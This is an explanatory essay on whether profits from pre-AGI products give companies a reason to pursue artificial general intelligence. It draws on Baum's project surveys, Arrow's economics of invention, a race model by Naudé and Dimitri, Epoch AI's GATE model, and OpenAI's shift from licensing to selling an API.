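# Does profit from early AI give companies a reason to pursue artificial general intelligence?

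## The question and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains at about human level or above. Several leading AI companies say they intend to build it. The research may be slow and expensive, and companies usually pay for research that will give them something to sell, preferably soon. So it matters whether the money that companies earn, or expect to earn, from AI systems short of AGI gives them a reason to keep pursuing it. If it does, the research can continue for a long time without a patron, and the companies will have something to lose if they agree to slow down.

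People usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, which is built for one task or field without aiming for general ability. Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could do almost nothing else. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, falls somewhere in between. It is a single trained model that a company sells for many different tasks. People disagree about whether such models are already AGI, a step towards it, or a detour. The same disagreement affects the term precursor technology, which means an AI system or technique short of AGI whose development is also a step towards AGI. A chess program can be a good product without being a precursor. Calling a product a precursor is a claim about where the research leads, and it may be wrong.

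AI research began with the goal of general intelligence and then mostly gave it up. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026, recounts that the ambitious early projects failed and that in the 1970s and 1980s mainstream researchers turned to domain-specific problems and special-purpose solutions. Calls for general-purpose systems came back between about 2004 and 2007. Their proponents adopted the label AGI, held a workshop for around 40 people in 2006, and later started their own conferences, journal and society because mainstream AI did not share their outlook. Practical work in AI was therefore narrow for a long time, and a company that wanted a product had little reason to turn to AGI researchers.

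The term has since acquired several meanings. Some AGI researchers use it for any system with the potential to solve problems in any domain given the right experience, even if its present skill is modest. Others mean a system that can do whatever humans can do. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* points to a purely commercial version in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which defines AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, enough profit counts as AGI, which nearly settles the question of whether profit leads to AGI. The definition at the start of this section covers only ability, because ability and earnings must be defined separately if one is to explain the other.

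### Profit-research synergy

The commercial objection to AGI research is that it takes too long to pay off. Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence* describes a panel whose members called on governments to fund the early work, arguing that public funders need not worry about shareholders or an investor's timetable. Start-ups and private investors could come in later, once AGI had become a feasible short-term goal. This position is reasonable if AGI research produces nothing to sell until it is nearly finished.

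Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, considered the opposite possibility in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017). He called it "AGI profit-R&D synergy" (R&D is research and development), shortened here to profit-research synergy. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, restate his definition as "circumstances in which long-term AGI R&D delivers short-term profits".

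Baum's interest was mainly political. In its summary of his survey, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute warns that policy could become much more difficult if AGI research brings companies near-term gains. Fitzgerald and colleagues say the synergy could determine how much AGI research companies do and how willing they are to submit to restrictive regulation. The reasoning is presumably that a company whose AGI research is a pure expense can suspend it and save money this year, giving up a distant and uncertain reward. If the research brings in income this year, the company also loses that income by pausing, and its managers have to explain the loss to shareholders and staff.

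Baum's definition is compact, and it is easy to slide from it to the larger claim that early profits drive companies towards AGI. That larger claim depends on the answers to three questions, which people often run together:

1. Do precursor technologies earn money?
2. Does the work that earns the money also advance AGI?
3. Do the earnings lead the company to do more of that work?

One of the small companies in the 2020 survey shows how the answers can differ. Peter Voss founded AGi3 in 2013 with the long-term goal of developing and commercialising AGI, and by 2020 the company was selling Aigo, a conversational assistant. We can't tell from the product's existence whether it made a profit, or whether Voss's team learned anything about general intelligence from improving it for customers (by giving it better voices, say, or linking it to a shop's ordering system), so this apparent textbook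 case of synergy may not be one. Even if Aigo both made money and advanced the research, the owners might have spent the proceeds on salespeople rather than on AGI research.

The link from earnings to further research is the one people most often take for granted. The research organisation RAND has simulated competition in AI under a range of assumptions, and in some scenarios widespread deployment generates returns that fund more investment, so early advantages compound. The simulations describe how the link could work, but they cannot show that companies behave this way. There is also some evidence that money alone is not enough to make a company pursue AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter in 2020 and found none, which they thought notable given the companies' resources.

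Even three positive answers would not show whether the company would have done the same research anyway. If its founders were set on AGI from the beginning and had investors willing to bear the losses, income from early products may have made their work easier without giving them the reason for it.

"Money" is also ambiguous, since it can mean revenue, profit or expected profit. Revenue is what customers pay. Profit is what remains after costs, which in AI include large computing bills for training (making the model) and inference (running it for users). A company can therefore take in a great deal of revenue and still lose money on every model. Expected profit is what managers and investors think the company will earn in future, and it can be enormous even when present profit is negative. Baum's definition refers to short-term profits, the most demanding of the three standards, and companies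 may well act on less. Growing revenue can persuade investors to put in more capital years before there is any profit, and a large enough expected profit can do so before there is any revenue. Keep the Future Human, an essay critical of the pursuit of AGI, says that companies and their investors invest heavily in AGI because they see AI as a driver of productivity for society and of profits for themselves, and that most companies are fairly honest about this. That claim is about expected profit, so it could be true of a company whose present products all lose money.

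### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

Baum's survey was the first attempt to collect evidence on any of this, although he designed it for wider purposes. He worked from openly published material: 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of conference proceedings, two online lists of projects, and keyword searches. He identified 45 active AGI projects in 30 countries. For each, he recorded the type of institution, nation, size, stated goals, any military connections, engagement with safety, and whether the project published its code. He did not record revenue or profit, so any evidence the survey offers about synergy is indirect.

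In 2020 Baum repeated the survey with McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy. They added searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. They counted a project as active if it had been visibly active at any time in the previous three years, even if it had since closed. Then they read each project's website, papers and press coverage and sorted it into categories by hand, which social scientists call coding. They acknowledge that this involves interpretation and that other researchers might sort the same projects differently.

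This time the count came to 72 projects in 37 countries. Most of the increase from 45 came from the better search. Of the 39 projects new to the survey, 24 had already been active in 2017, but Baum had missed them. Adding these and one more that had since lapsed brings the 2017 total to 70, so the field had hardly grown.

Fitzgerald and colleagues applied the same coding rules to all three sets of projects:

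| | 2017, as first identified | 2017, with later finds | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| At private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| At publicly traded companies | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| At academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Stating profit as a goal | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Some projects belong to two types of institution at once, and many belong to types that the table omits.

Only the last two columns give a fair comparison over time. On the corrected data, the number of projects at private companies rose from 32 to 39, and the number at academic institutions fell from 21 to 15. Comparing the first column with the last would overstate the growth at private companies, from 11 projects to 39, because 29 of the newly identified projects were at private companies. The authors found 14 of those 29 through Crunchbase, a database of companies.

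Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that the rise may be evidence of growing profit-research synergy, presumably because companies enter a field when it becomes profitable. They also suggest that interest in all kinds of AI grew between 2017 and 2020, and AGI companies grew with it. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. They attribute the academic decline mainly to project leaders leaving, often for other AI work and in one case to retire, so it is weak evidence about profit in either direction. The 2020 figure may also be somewhat too low. Six of the projects in the corrected 2017 total had no public presence that year and were discovered only later, and the 2020 count would have missed similar projects.

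Counting companies has a more basic problem. A company can run for years on its founder's savings or investors' money without earning anything. The count also gives a one-person side project the same weight as DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, even though the largest projects had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest. Most of the newly found projects were small. A net gain of seven private companies in three years is therefore equally compatible with strong synergy and with no synergy.

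The projects' statements about their own motives are hardly more informative. Only three stated profit as a goal (AGi3, Curious AI and Xephor Solutions), although 45 of the 72 were at for-profit companies. Of those 45, 26 stated the goal of benefiting humanity, and three explicitly rejected profit. Fitzgerald and colleagues think the true number of profit-seeking projects may be larger than three. They coded explicit statements and ignored context, so they did not count a company that marketed AGI as a business product without calling profit its aim. They coded AGi3 as seeking profit because the company wrote on its website of "developing and commercializing" AGI. The head of Montréal AI used almost the same words about his company's technology, yet the survey lists only humanitarian and intellectual goals for its AGI project, perhaps because the coding rules set aside statements about parent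 organisations. Fitzgerald and colleagues also acknowledge that a company might sell AGI as a means to some other end.

The authors also listed 39 other projects, most of them small and corporate, that advertised a focus on AGI but showed little or no sign of working on it. This less prominent result may be more relevant to money. One possible reason for it, they write, is that the AGI label attracted attention and had become a valuable brand. If so, some people expected to gain from the label before they had done any of the research.

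In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues cautiously concluded that there were "hints" of synergy, but not the massive synergies they associated with certain other types of AI. The evidence was so indirect that "hints" seems about as much as it could support.

In hindsight, the survey's largest problem is that it excluded projects that worked only on deep learning and related techniques, unless the people running them said explicitly that they were trying to build AGI. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was behind much of the most successful work in AI by 2020. DeepMind and OpenAI qualified under this rule, but Google Brain, another of Google's research groups, did not, because the authors judged that it focused on narrow AI. The rule was sensible because there were too many deep-learning projects to examine one by one, they would have swamped the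 rest of the survey, and researchers disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. But if deep learning is a precursor technology, then many companies were already doing precursor work, some of them at a profit, and the survey did not count them. The "other types of AI" with massive synergies may themselves have been steps toward AGI. The authors acknowledged that the landscape would look substantially different if AGI could come from these techniques.

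By 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all said they aimed to build AGI, according to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). *Keep the Future Human* has since collected similar statements from the heads of xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Alibaba had no visible AGI project in 2020. All six companies build general-purpose models with deep learning, and Wang complains that many people now treat AGI as the same thing as large language models, the text-trained systems behind products like ChatGPT.

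There are three views on how profit from early AI affects companies' pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first is that early products lead companies towards AGI, because the improvements that win customers are largely the ones that make a model more general, and the income pays for further improvements. The second is that profit leads companies away from AGI and towards narrower products, since most customers want a particular job done cheaply and reliably and will not pay extra for generality. The third is that companies pursue AGI whatever their early products earn, because the eventual reward, the fear that a rival will get there first or their founders' convictions are reason enough.

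## The economics of funding long research with early products

Economists have long expected companies to spend too little on research, especially when its results are far off. Arrow gave the classic account in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He cites a 1959 article by Richard Nelson on basic science as taking a similar view.

Arrow treats invention as the production of information, which is hard to produce for profit. Nobody can predict what research will find, and a company cannot easily pass the risk to someone else, because a team insured against failure has less reason to succeed. The results are also hard to sell, because buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Employees also take what they know to other firms. Patents help only partly. Arrow imagines an inventor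 who discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. No workable patent law would let the inventor collect everything the discovery was worth, because that would mean charging everyone who used the metal for its heat resistance, any other inventor whom the result prompted to test similar metals, and everyone who benefited from those later discoveries.

Arrow concludes that private companies will invest less in research than would be best for society, and that the shortfall will be greater the more basic the research is. This is because the only output of basic research is information for use in further research, and the value of that information is largely guesswork. A company can fund a great deal of profitable research and still fall short of what would be best for society.

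Delay also reduces the value of the payoff. If a company discounts future income at 10% a year, $500 billion that arrives in 20 years is worth about $74 billion today. The company may also keep only part of the value it creates, a share economists call appropriability. Nobody knows how large that share would be for AGI. The first company to succeed might dominate the market for years, or rivals might copy it within months and compete the price down until customers got most of the benefit.

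Companies still pay for some basic research. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises several reasons that the economist Nathan Rosenberg proposed. A firm may have to take part in a research community to keep up with it. A firm can also use research to show a buyer that it is competent, which matters where a government is the only customer. People inside the firm may want to do research for reasons their employer does not share. None of these reasons requires the research to lead to a product.

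### A decision rule

A simple rule shows where early products come into the calculation. It is an illustration, and its numbers are imaginary.

Suppose a company can assign its researchers either to a general programme aimed at AGI or to the best narrow product available. The narrow product would bring in a, after all its costs. The general programme costs c, and before subtracting that cost it earns a near-term profit of π from precursor technologies. It also raises the company's chance of winning the AGI market by p. Winning would be worth V to the company, after discounting for delay. The general programme is therefore worth π − c + pV, and the company should prefer it if this is more than a. Rearranging gives the smallest increase in the chance of winning that would justify the programme:

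p* = (c − π + a) / V

Suppose c is $10 billion and a is $1 billion. The table shows p* at three levels of near-term profit, first if AGI would be worth $500 billion to the company, and then if rivals and customers would take nine-tenths of that, leaving the company $50 billion.

| Near-term profit (π) | p* if V is $500 billion | p* if V is $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2.2% | 22% |
| $6 billion | 1% | 10% |
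| $12 billion | no belief in AGI needed | no belief in AGI needed |

In the bottom row, the general programme earns $2 billion after costs, twice what the narrow product would, so even managers who thought AGI impossible should run it. At π = 10, where the general programme only breaks even, they would do better with the narrow product.

A boom that raises the profits of general AI (π) and narrow AI (a) by the same amount leaves p* unchanged. The general programme benefits when π rises relative to a, so we can't conclude much from evidence that AI is profitable until we know which kind of AI the profits come from.

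The table also shows when early profit would change a company's decision. In the left-hand column, managers who think the programme would add five percentage points to their chance of winning should go ahead even without an early product. Managers who put the figure at 0.1 points should refuse even with $6 billion of near-term profit. The $6 billion changes the decision only for managers whose estimate lies between 1 and 2.2 points. In the right-hand column, where AGI is worth a tenth as much to the company, the range is ten times as wide, from 10 to 22 points. Early profit therefore matters most where managers expect to keep little of AGI's value. People who agree about a company's accounts can still disagree about its motives, partly because anyone who believes that V is enormous will think the early products hardly matter.

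### Three ways in which early products help

Early products most directly give a company a reason to pursue general intelligence through π. This requires a product that earns money and is also part of the general programme. Income from a chess program from which its makers learn nothing about general intelligence belongs in a, where it makes the general programme less attractive.

Products can also supply cash, which matters if investors do not fund every worthwhile project on fair terms. Arrow observes that industry relies far more on internal than on external equity finance. One reason he gives is that managers who pass risk to outside shareholders no longer receive the full reward of their decisions, so they have less incentive to make good ones. His point about selling information presumably applies to investors too, since a company cannot fully explain a promising research idea without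 risking giving it away. Arrow thought the best private remedy, though imperfect, was for large corporations to run many projects, each small compared with the company's revenue, so that the corporation insures itself. An AGI programme fits this description only if the rest of the company is very large.

In the example above, suppose that every dollar from outside costs the company $1.30. With V at $500 billion and no near-term profit, a programme funded entirely with outside money now needs p to be at least 2.8%. If the company can put in $6 billion of its own, the requirement falls to about 2.4%, whether that money comes from search advertising, phones or a precursor.

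Early products can also provide evidence about whether the research is making progress. In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) point out that companies fund research in stages and can review a project at each stage using the latest information. The right test for starting a project therefore differs from the test for paying for all of it in advance.

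Suppose V is $500 billion, π is zero and the managers think the programme has a 1.5% chance of winning. That is below the 2.2% threshold, so they should refuse if they must commit the whole $10 billion at once. But suppose $2 billion would buy a precursor that shows whether the approach is promising. They expect good news one time in five. After good news the chance of winning is 7.5%, and after bad news it is zero, so the overall chance is still 1.5%. With good news they spend the other $8 billion for an expected return of $37.5 billion, a gain of $29.5 billion. With bad news they stop and make the narrow product, which brings in $1 billion. The whole plan is worth 0.2 × 29.5 + 0.8 × 1 − 2, or $4.7 billion, compared with $1 billion from going straight to the narrow product. The managers should start, even though they will probably give up after the first stage.

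This benefit does not depend on sales. A laboratory demonstration may lose money and still be strong evidence that an approach works, while a popular product may be evidence only that people like it. An early precursor can also produce discouraging evidence and so end a programme that would otherwise have continued.

Past profit is not in itself a reason for more research. Suppose a company's products earned $12 billion last year, but its next programme will earn nothing before AGI. That programme still has to pass the 2.2% test, because the company has the $12 billion whether or not it goes ahead, and could pay the money out to shareholders. Past profit affects the decision if it saves the company from raising expensive outside finance, or if it is evidence about the future, for example that customers will buy the next model too. It may also affect the decision less rationally, since managers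 with spare cash can spend it on research they find exciting. Pointing out that today's AI products fund later research therefore doesn't explain why a company chooses to spend its profit that way.

### Existing profits and rivals

A profitable product can also make a company less keen on the next invention. Arrow's argument for this concerns a process that makes an existing product cheaper to produce. Suppose customers would buy 100 units of a product if it were free, and one fewer for every dollar added to the price. Each unit costs $60 to make. A monopolist does best to charge $80, selling 20 units for a profit of $400. If a new process cut the cost to $10 per unit, the monopolist would charge $55, sell 45 units and make $2,025. The invention is worth $1,625 to the monopolist, because it was already making $400.

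If the makers of the product compete instead, they make no profit to begin with, and an independent inventor can license the process to all of them. A royalty of $45 a unit brings the price to $55 and earns the inventor the full $2,025. The inventor's gain exceeds the monopolist's by the profit the monopolist already had. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist partly replaces its own earnings.

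Arrow shows that the effect depends on the size of the invention. If the new process reduced the cost only to $50, the independent inventor would earn $400 and the monopolist would gain $225. The difference in dollars is smaller than for the large invention, but the monopolist now has little more than half the inventor's incentive, compared with about four-fifths before. The difference can never exceed the monopolist's old profit. The effect should therefore be minor for something as large as AGI is supposed to be, provided the company can keep a good part of the value.

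The decision rule can include this by replacing V with V − E, where E is the discounted value of the existing profits that the company would lose if it achieved AGI. Suppose E is $25 billion and the programme earns no near-term profit. If V is $500 billion, p* rises only from 2.2% to 2.3%. If V is $50 billion, p* doubles from 22% to 44%. Adding $6 billion of near-term profit then lowers it to 20%, close to the 22% for a company with no products. A successful early product can encourage AGI research by raising π and discourage it by raising E, and the two effects may nearly cancel out.

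This all assumes that nobody else can make the invention. Arrow explicitly defines monopoly as having real barriers to entry, and he regards a temporary monopoly that newcomers can overturn with their own innovations as closer to competition. If a rival may achieve AGI, the company could lose its existing profits even if it stops its own research, so it should not count all of them as a cost of continuing. With V at $50 billion, the company would face the original 22% test if it were certain of losing its existing business to a rival, and a test of about 29% if it thought the chances were even.

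Fear of a rival can also give the established company a stronger motive for research than the newcomer has. If a single seller would make $100 million, but two sellers competing on price would make $30 million each, the newcomer gains $30 million by entering and the established company loses $70 million. The established company will therefore pay more to get there first, provided that getting there first keeps the newcomer out. The motive is weak where the established company can copy the newcomer a few months later at little cost, or where its managers think the rival will win whatever they do. A crowded field also lowers each company's chance of winning.

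### A race with a second prize

The decision rule takes the behavior of a company's rivals as given. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models that behavior directly and includes a prize for partial success that closely resembles profit from early AI. The model is an all-pay contest, in which every entrant pays its own costs and the losers get nothing back.

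There are two teams, each deciding how much to invest in the race. The winner gets AGI, whose value Naudé and Dimitri set at 1. If the teams invest x₁ and x₂, team 1's chance of winning is

m₁ × x₁ / (h₁ + x₁ + x₂)

and team 2's chance has the same form. Here m is the highest chance the team could have with its technology, however much it spent, and h measures how hard the research is for that team. Because of h, a team can fail even when it has no opponent. Each unit of investment costs the team k. (Naudé and Dimitri write a, b and c for m, h and k.) They assume that each team wants the greatest possible chance of winning, as long as it does not expect to lose money.

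Under these assumptions, a team breaks even when the two teams' combined investment equals m/k − h, calculated with that team's own values. Naudé and Dimitri call this number the team's competition coefficient, ρ. The team with the higher ρ invests up to that level, and the other team stays out because it would lose money at that total. If neither team has a ρ above zero, neither invests. If both teams have the same positive ρ, they can split the investment in any proportion. The same reasoning applies to any number of teams.

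For example, suppose two teams both have m = 0.4 and k = 1, but the research is slightly easier for team 1 (h = 0.3) than for team 2 (h = 0.35). Their coefficients are 0.1 and 0.05. Team 1 invests 0.1 and has a 10% chance of reaching AGI, while team 2 invests nothing.

Naudé and Dimitri then add an intermediate prize for a valuable result short of AGI, worth α times as much as AGI, where α is between 0 and 1. The same investment gives a team a chance at both prizes. If d is the highest chance a team could have of getting this prize alone, m + αd replaces m in the calculation of which teams enter and how much they invest. Suppose the intermediate prize is worth a fifth as much as AGI (α = 0.2) and d is 0.5. Team 1's coefficient rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so it invests twice as much, and its chance of AGI rises from 10% to 16%. Team 2 still stays out.

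The formula that Naudé and Dimitri print for the chance of AGI would give 20% in this case, because it includes the expected value of the intermediate prize. Their original equation for the chance of winning gives 16%, which is still an increase, but a smaller one than they report.

An intermediate prize can also start a race that would not otherwise happen. If h rises to 0.45 for both teams, neither has a coefficient above zero without the prize, so neither enters. With the prize, the coefficient is 0.05, which leads to some investment and a 4% chance of AGI. This is the clearest theoretical case for early profit as a cause of AGI research. The prize may also change which team takes part. If one team is much better at making products, its higher d can give it the higher coefficient even when the other team is better placed to achieve AGI.

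The result also depends on the teams' motives. In the first example, which has no intermediate prize, suppose team 1 maximizes profit while team 2 still maximizes its chance of winning. Team 1 then invests only about 0.044, less than it would if it were also trying to maximize its chance of winning. That lets team 2 compete, though it invests only 0.006, and the chance that anyone achieves AGI falls from 10% to under 6%. An intermediate prize would still encourage a profit-seeking leader to invest more. With no opponent, such a team would raise its investment from about 0.046 to 0.087.

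The model depends on some strong assumptions. The teams decide only once, so they cannot change course after learning from an early product. A team that spends until it expects to make no profit does not resemble most companies, although it may resemble founders who care mainly about being first. With two like-minded teams, the model has only one entrant except in a tie, whereas several companies have announced that they are pursuing AGI. Naudé and Dimitri think the field will stay small and point out that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning, but even a field of three companies is larger than the model predicts.

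The most important assumption in Naudé and Dimitri's model, which they state explicitly, is that investment in the same technology produces both the intermediate prize and AGI. The model therefore describes a case in which work on products also advances AGI. If a company could win the intermediate prize more cheaply with narrow research, the prize might lead it to leave the AGI race.

Naudé and Dimitri mainly want to know how governments can avoid an "unfriendly" AGI, one that ignores or harms human welfare. They build on an earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams skimp on safety to win and the danger grows with the number of teams. One of their proposals is to tax AGI according to how unfriendly it is, from nothing for the best result to 100% for the worst. The winner would keep less, so teams would invest less. In the first example, a 25% tax that was certain to apply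 would leave no team willing to enter. If the intermediate prize were available and untaxed, the rate would have to be 50%, so profitable early products make companies harder to discourage.

Naudé and Dimitri also recommend public procurement, in which a government would pay for advanced AI and require developers to build in certain constraints. The government could use procurement to offer an intermediate prize and to coordinate companies' work so that they compete less. They acknowledge that public procurement of AGI would amount to nationalising it. There is some tension in the proposal, because by their own reasoning an intermediate prize makes AGI more likely, which they say makes public control more urgent. Their equations include a score for how friendly an AGI is, which sets the tax rate, but they do not model how a government's conditions or a team's choices would change that score,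 so the claim that procurement would make AGI friendlier needs other support.

### How much investment could AGI justify?

The value of V used so far is hypothetical. The research organisation Epoch AI has tried to estimate a related quantity, which is how much the world should invest in AI if AI will eventually be able to do all human work. Its *GATE* (2025) introduces an economic model of the same name, and a longer technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), gives the equations.

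In Epoch AI's model, society invests in chips, data centres and research, which increase the computing power available for AI and make better use of it. With more computing power, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. This raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. An imaginary "social planner" makes all the investment decisions to give a representative household the most valuable stream of consumption over time. The model also includes obstacles, such as diminishing returns to research and the high cost of adding computing capacity quickly.

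The planner spends heavily on AI. According to Epoch AI, investment in computing might exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. With the model's standard settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI describes as unrealistic. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports a figure of $25 trillion for 2025, or 24% of world output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, one of the largest announced by then, was a $500 billion commitment. Potlogea and Ho explain the result mainly by the size of the potential gain: workers around the world earn roughly $50 trillion a year, and full automation would shift much of that to AI.

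The planner makes most of the investment before AI has produced much of value, because of what automation will be worth later. If a company thought in the same way, V would be so large that current profit would hardly affect its decision. For example, if V were $5 trillion, a tenth of one year's wages, p* in the decision rule would be 0.22% with no near-term profit.

Partial success is also worth a lot in GATE. Potlogea and Ho report that economic growth could exceed 20% a year by the time AI can do 30% of tasks. The planner therefore gets a return before AGI, which in Naudé and Dimitri's terms would be a very large intermediate prize.

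Unlike this planner, which counts benefits to everyone, a company counts only the benefits it keeps. Epoch AI's GATE model has an optional setting for this problem, which makes the planner underestimate what research on hardware and software will achieve. Potlogea and Ho tried it with an underestimate by a factor of ten and found that investment in the first year barely changed. They take this as a sign that companies' limited ability to capture the benefits is not the full explanation for the gap between the model and reality. But the setting does not change the value of automation or the return on buying more chips. It therefore does not test the case of a company that expects to keep a tenth of AGI's value and so faces a prize a tenth the size, as in the second column of the earlier table.

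Uncertainty has a larger effect. Potlogea and Ho ran the model again with both the underestimate of research and a planner who saw a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks. First-year investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. In this version the planner learns from results, much as Roberts and Weitzman describe. Each new level of automation rules out some of the pessimistic possibilities, and the planner adjusts investment. The technical paper assumes, though, that full automation is always possible in the end, so the planner's doubts always eventually prove mistaken, which investors in real companies cannot count on.

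Critics have found other problems with GATE. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* were astonished by its standard forecast of 23% world economic growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho also consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI says that GATE's results depend on the assumptions a user chooses and are not its own forecasts. The model assumes that software can do every kind of job, including physical work that would need robots, and leaves out shortages of training data. Other omissions, such as AI's effect on research in other fields, would make the model too cautious. Potlogea and Ho say they do not know exactly why actual investment is so much lower than in the model.

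For companies, GATE's largest omission is probably competition. The technical paper acknowledges that a model with a single planner cannot represent rival AI developers, their power over prices or the timing of their releases. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE, suggests that this could matter a great deal, because companies in markets where the winner takes most of the profit may overinvest at first to strengthen their claim to later monopoly profits. He also doubts that the world is spending too little on AI research, because companies ignore the risks they create for others as well as the benefits. For either reason, a company could spend more than society would want, even if it spends only a small fraction of what GATE's planner would choose.

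## The view that early products lead companies towards AGI

GATE's planner spends heavily on AI because of what full automation will eventually be worth. On the first of the three views, near-term profit would be high enough to justify the general programme by itself under the earlier decision rule. A developer of general-purpose models sells what its researchers build, so successful research improves its product. A model that can do more kinds of work will appeal to more customers. Most of what the economy pays for is human labour, and a model that could do nearly all of it would be AGI. Managers who cared only about profit would therefore fund much of the research towards AGI, because they could sell each improvement along the way.

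### How OpenAI came to sell its research

OpenAI did not hold this view at first. It had no commercial product when Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. In announcing the deal, OpenAI (2019) wrote that its research needed a great deal of capital for computing power, and that the obvious way to cover the cost was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that licensing was meant to fund the building of AGI, and that the company would not license anything if doing so went against its mission.

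In 2019, then, OpenAI saw precursor technology as a source of cash. The company had already chosen its goal, and it expected product work to get in the way. This is closer to the view that profit leads companies away from AGI. The announcement also suggests why a product looked like a distraction. Building an AI system at the time, it noted, still took a lot of manual engineering for each well-defined task, so a team that built one for customers would probably have spent its time on that customer's task. (OpenAI's definition of AGI there was more demanding than the one used here. It meant a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human.)

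Eleven months later, OpenAI was selling a product, an API (application programming interface) that let other companies' software send text to OpenAI's GPT-3 models and receive text back. In its launch post, OpenAI (2020) contrasted the API with most AI systems, which are designed for one use, and invited customers to try it on virtually any task in English. Customers could adapt it by showing it a few examples of a task or by training it further on their own data. They did much of the work of adapting the model to particular tasks, so OpenAI could keep working on one general model. That September, OpenAI (2020) also carried out the original plan by licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

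In the launch post, OpenAI gave the usual financial reason, that commercial products help pay for research, safety and policy work. It also made a stronger claim, which reverses the one from 2019: the API "has pushed us to sharpen our focus on general-purpose AI technology". OpenAI added that many of its teams had begun using the API, which freed them to work on machine learning instead of the engineering needed to run large models.

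If this is accurate, it is a good example of profit and research helping each other, since customers paid for generality and the product saved researchers time. But the evidence is thin. The post does not give revenue or name a research decision that the API changed, and OpenAI had good reason to reassure readers that selling products would not distract it. OpenAI also built GPT-3 before it had any customers for it, and we can't tell what its researchers would have done without the API.

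### Why pay for the next model?

An early general product might sell well without giving its maker a reason to build a better one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, addressed this in *Three Observations* (2025), a short essay on the economics of AI. He defines AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields, which is close to the definition used here.

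Altman first observes that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step in intelligence costs more than the last. He also observes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. Third, he argues that the social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows "super-exponentially", meaning that the multiplier itself keeps rising. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

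A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the third observation. Suppose each step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before. In one case, the model's value to the company rises fivefold with each step. In the other, it rises fivefold with the first step, tenfold with the second and twentyfold with the third.

| Step | Cost | Value, rising fivefold each time | Value, with a rising multiplier |
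|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| 2 | $10 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 3 | $100 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| 4 | $1 trillion | $500 billion | $4 trillion |

Value grows exponentially or faster in both cases, but in the first the company should stop after the second step, and only in the second is it profitable to continue. Altman offers no data for the third observation, so his essay asserts what an investor would want him to prove. He is also writing about value to society, most of which a company may never collect. Although his company wants investors to pay for the next step, he compares AI to the transistor and remarks that we don't think much about transistor companies because the gains from transistors are so widely distributed.

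His second observation may support the first view more than he claims. If a given level of ability becomes ten times cheaper every year, rivals will soon offer the equivalent of a developer's finished model for much less, and revenue from that model will shrink unless use grows enough to make up for the lower price. The developer needs a better model to keep charging a premium. The replacement effect, by which existing profits discourage a company from inventing something new, should then be weak, because those profits are disappearing anyway. But the same fall in price leaves the company only a short time to recover the cost of the next model.

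In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), has since described the whole process as a loop. She writes that investment in computing power leads to better research and more capable models, which lead to better products and wider adoption. Adoption brings in revenue, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". As evidence, she gives three years of figures for OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electrical power it draws, and for its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). The last row of this table divides one by the other.

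| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, gigawatts | 0.2 | 0.6 | about 1.9 |
| Run rate | $2 billion | $6 billion | over $20 billion |
| Run rate per gigawatt | $10 billion | $10 billion | about $10.5 billion |

OpenAI's computing power and revenue rose almost exactly together, and Friar firmly believes that more computing power would have brought in customers faster. But growing revenue probably also leads OpenAI to buy more computing power, since she writes that the company commits capital in stages as it sees real demand. Her figures also do not separate training from inference. Inference capacity serves existing customers, so a company could triple it every year without doing more research.

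The last row can be interpreted in different ways. OpenAI's models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025, yet OpenAI earned about the same amount per gigawatt. Better models may have allowed it to sell ten times as much without running out of willing customers, which would support the idea that making models more capable pays for itself. Alternatively, OpenAI may have grown mostly by selling more of roughly the same service, which a company could do even if it had almost stopped trying to make its models more general.

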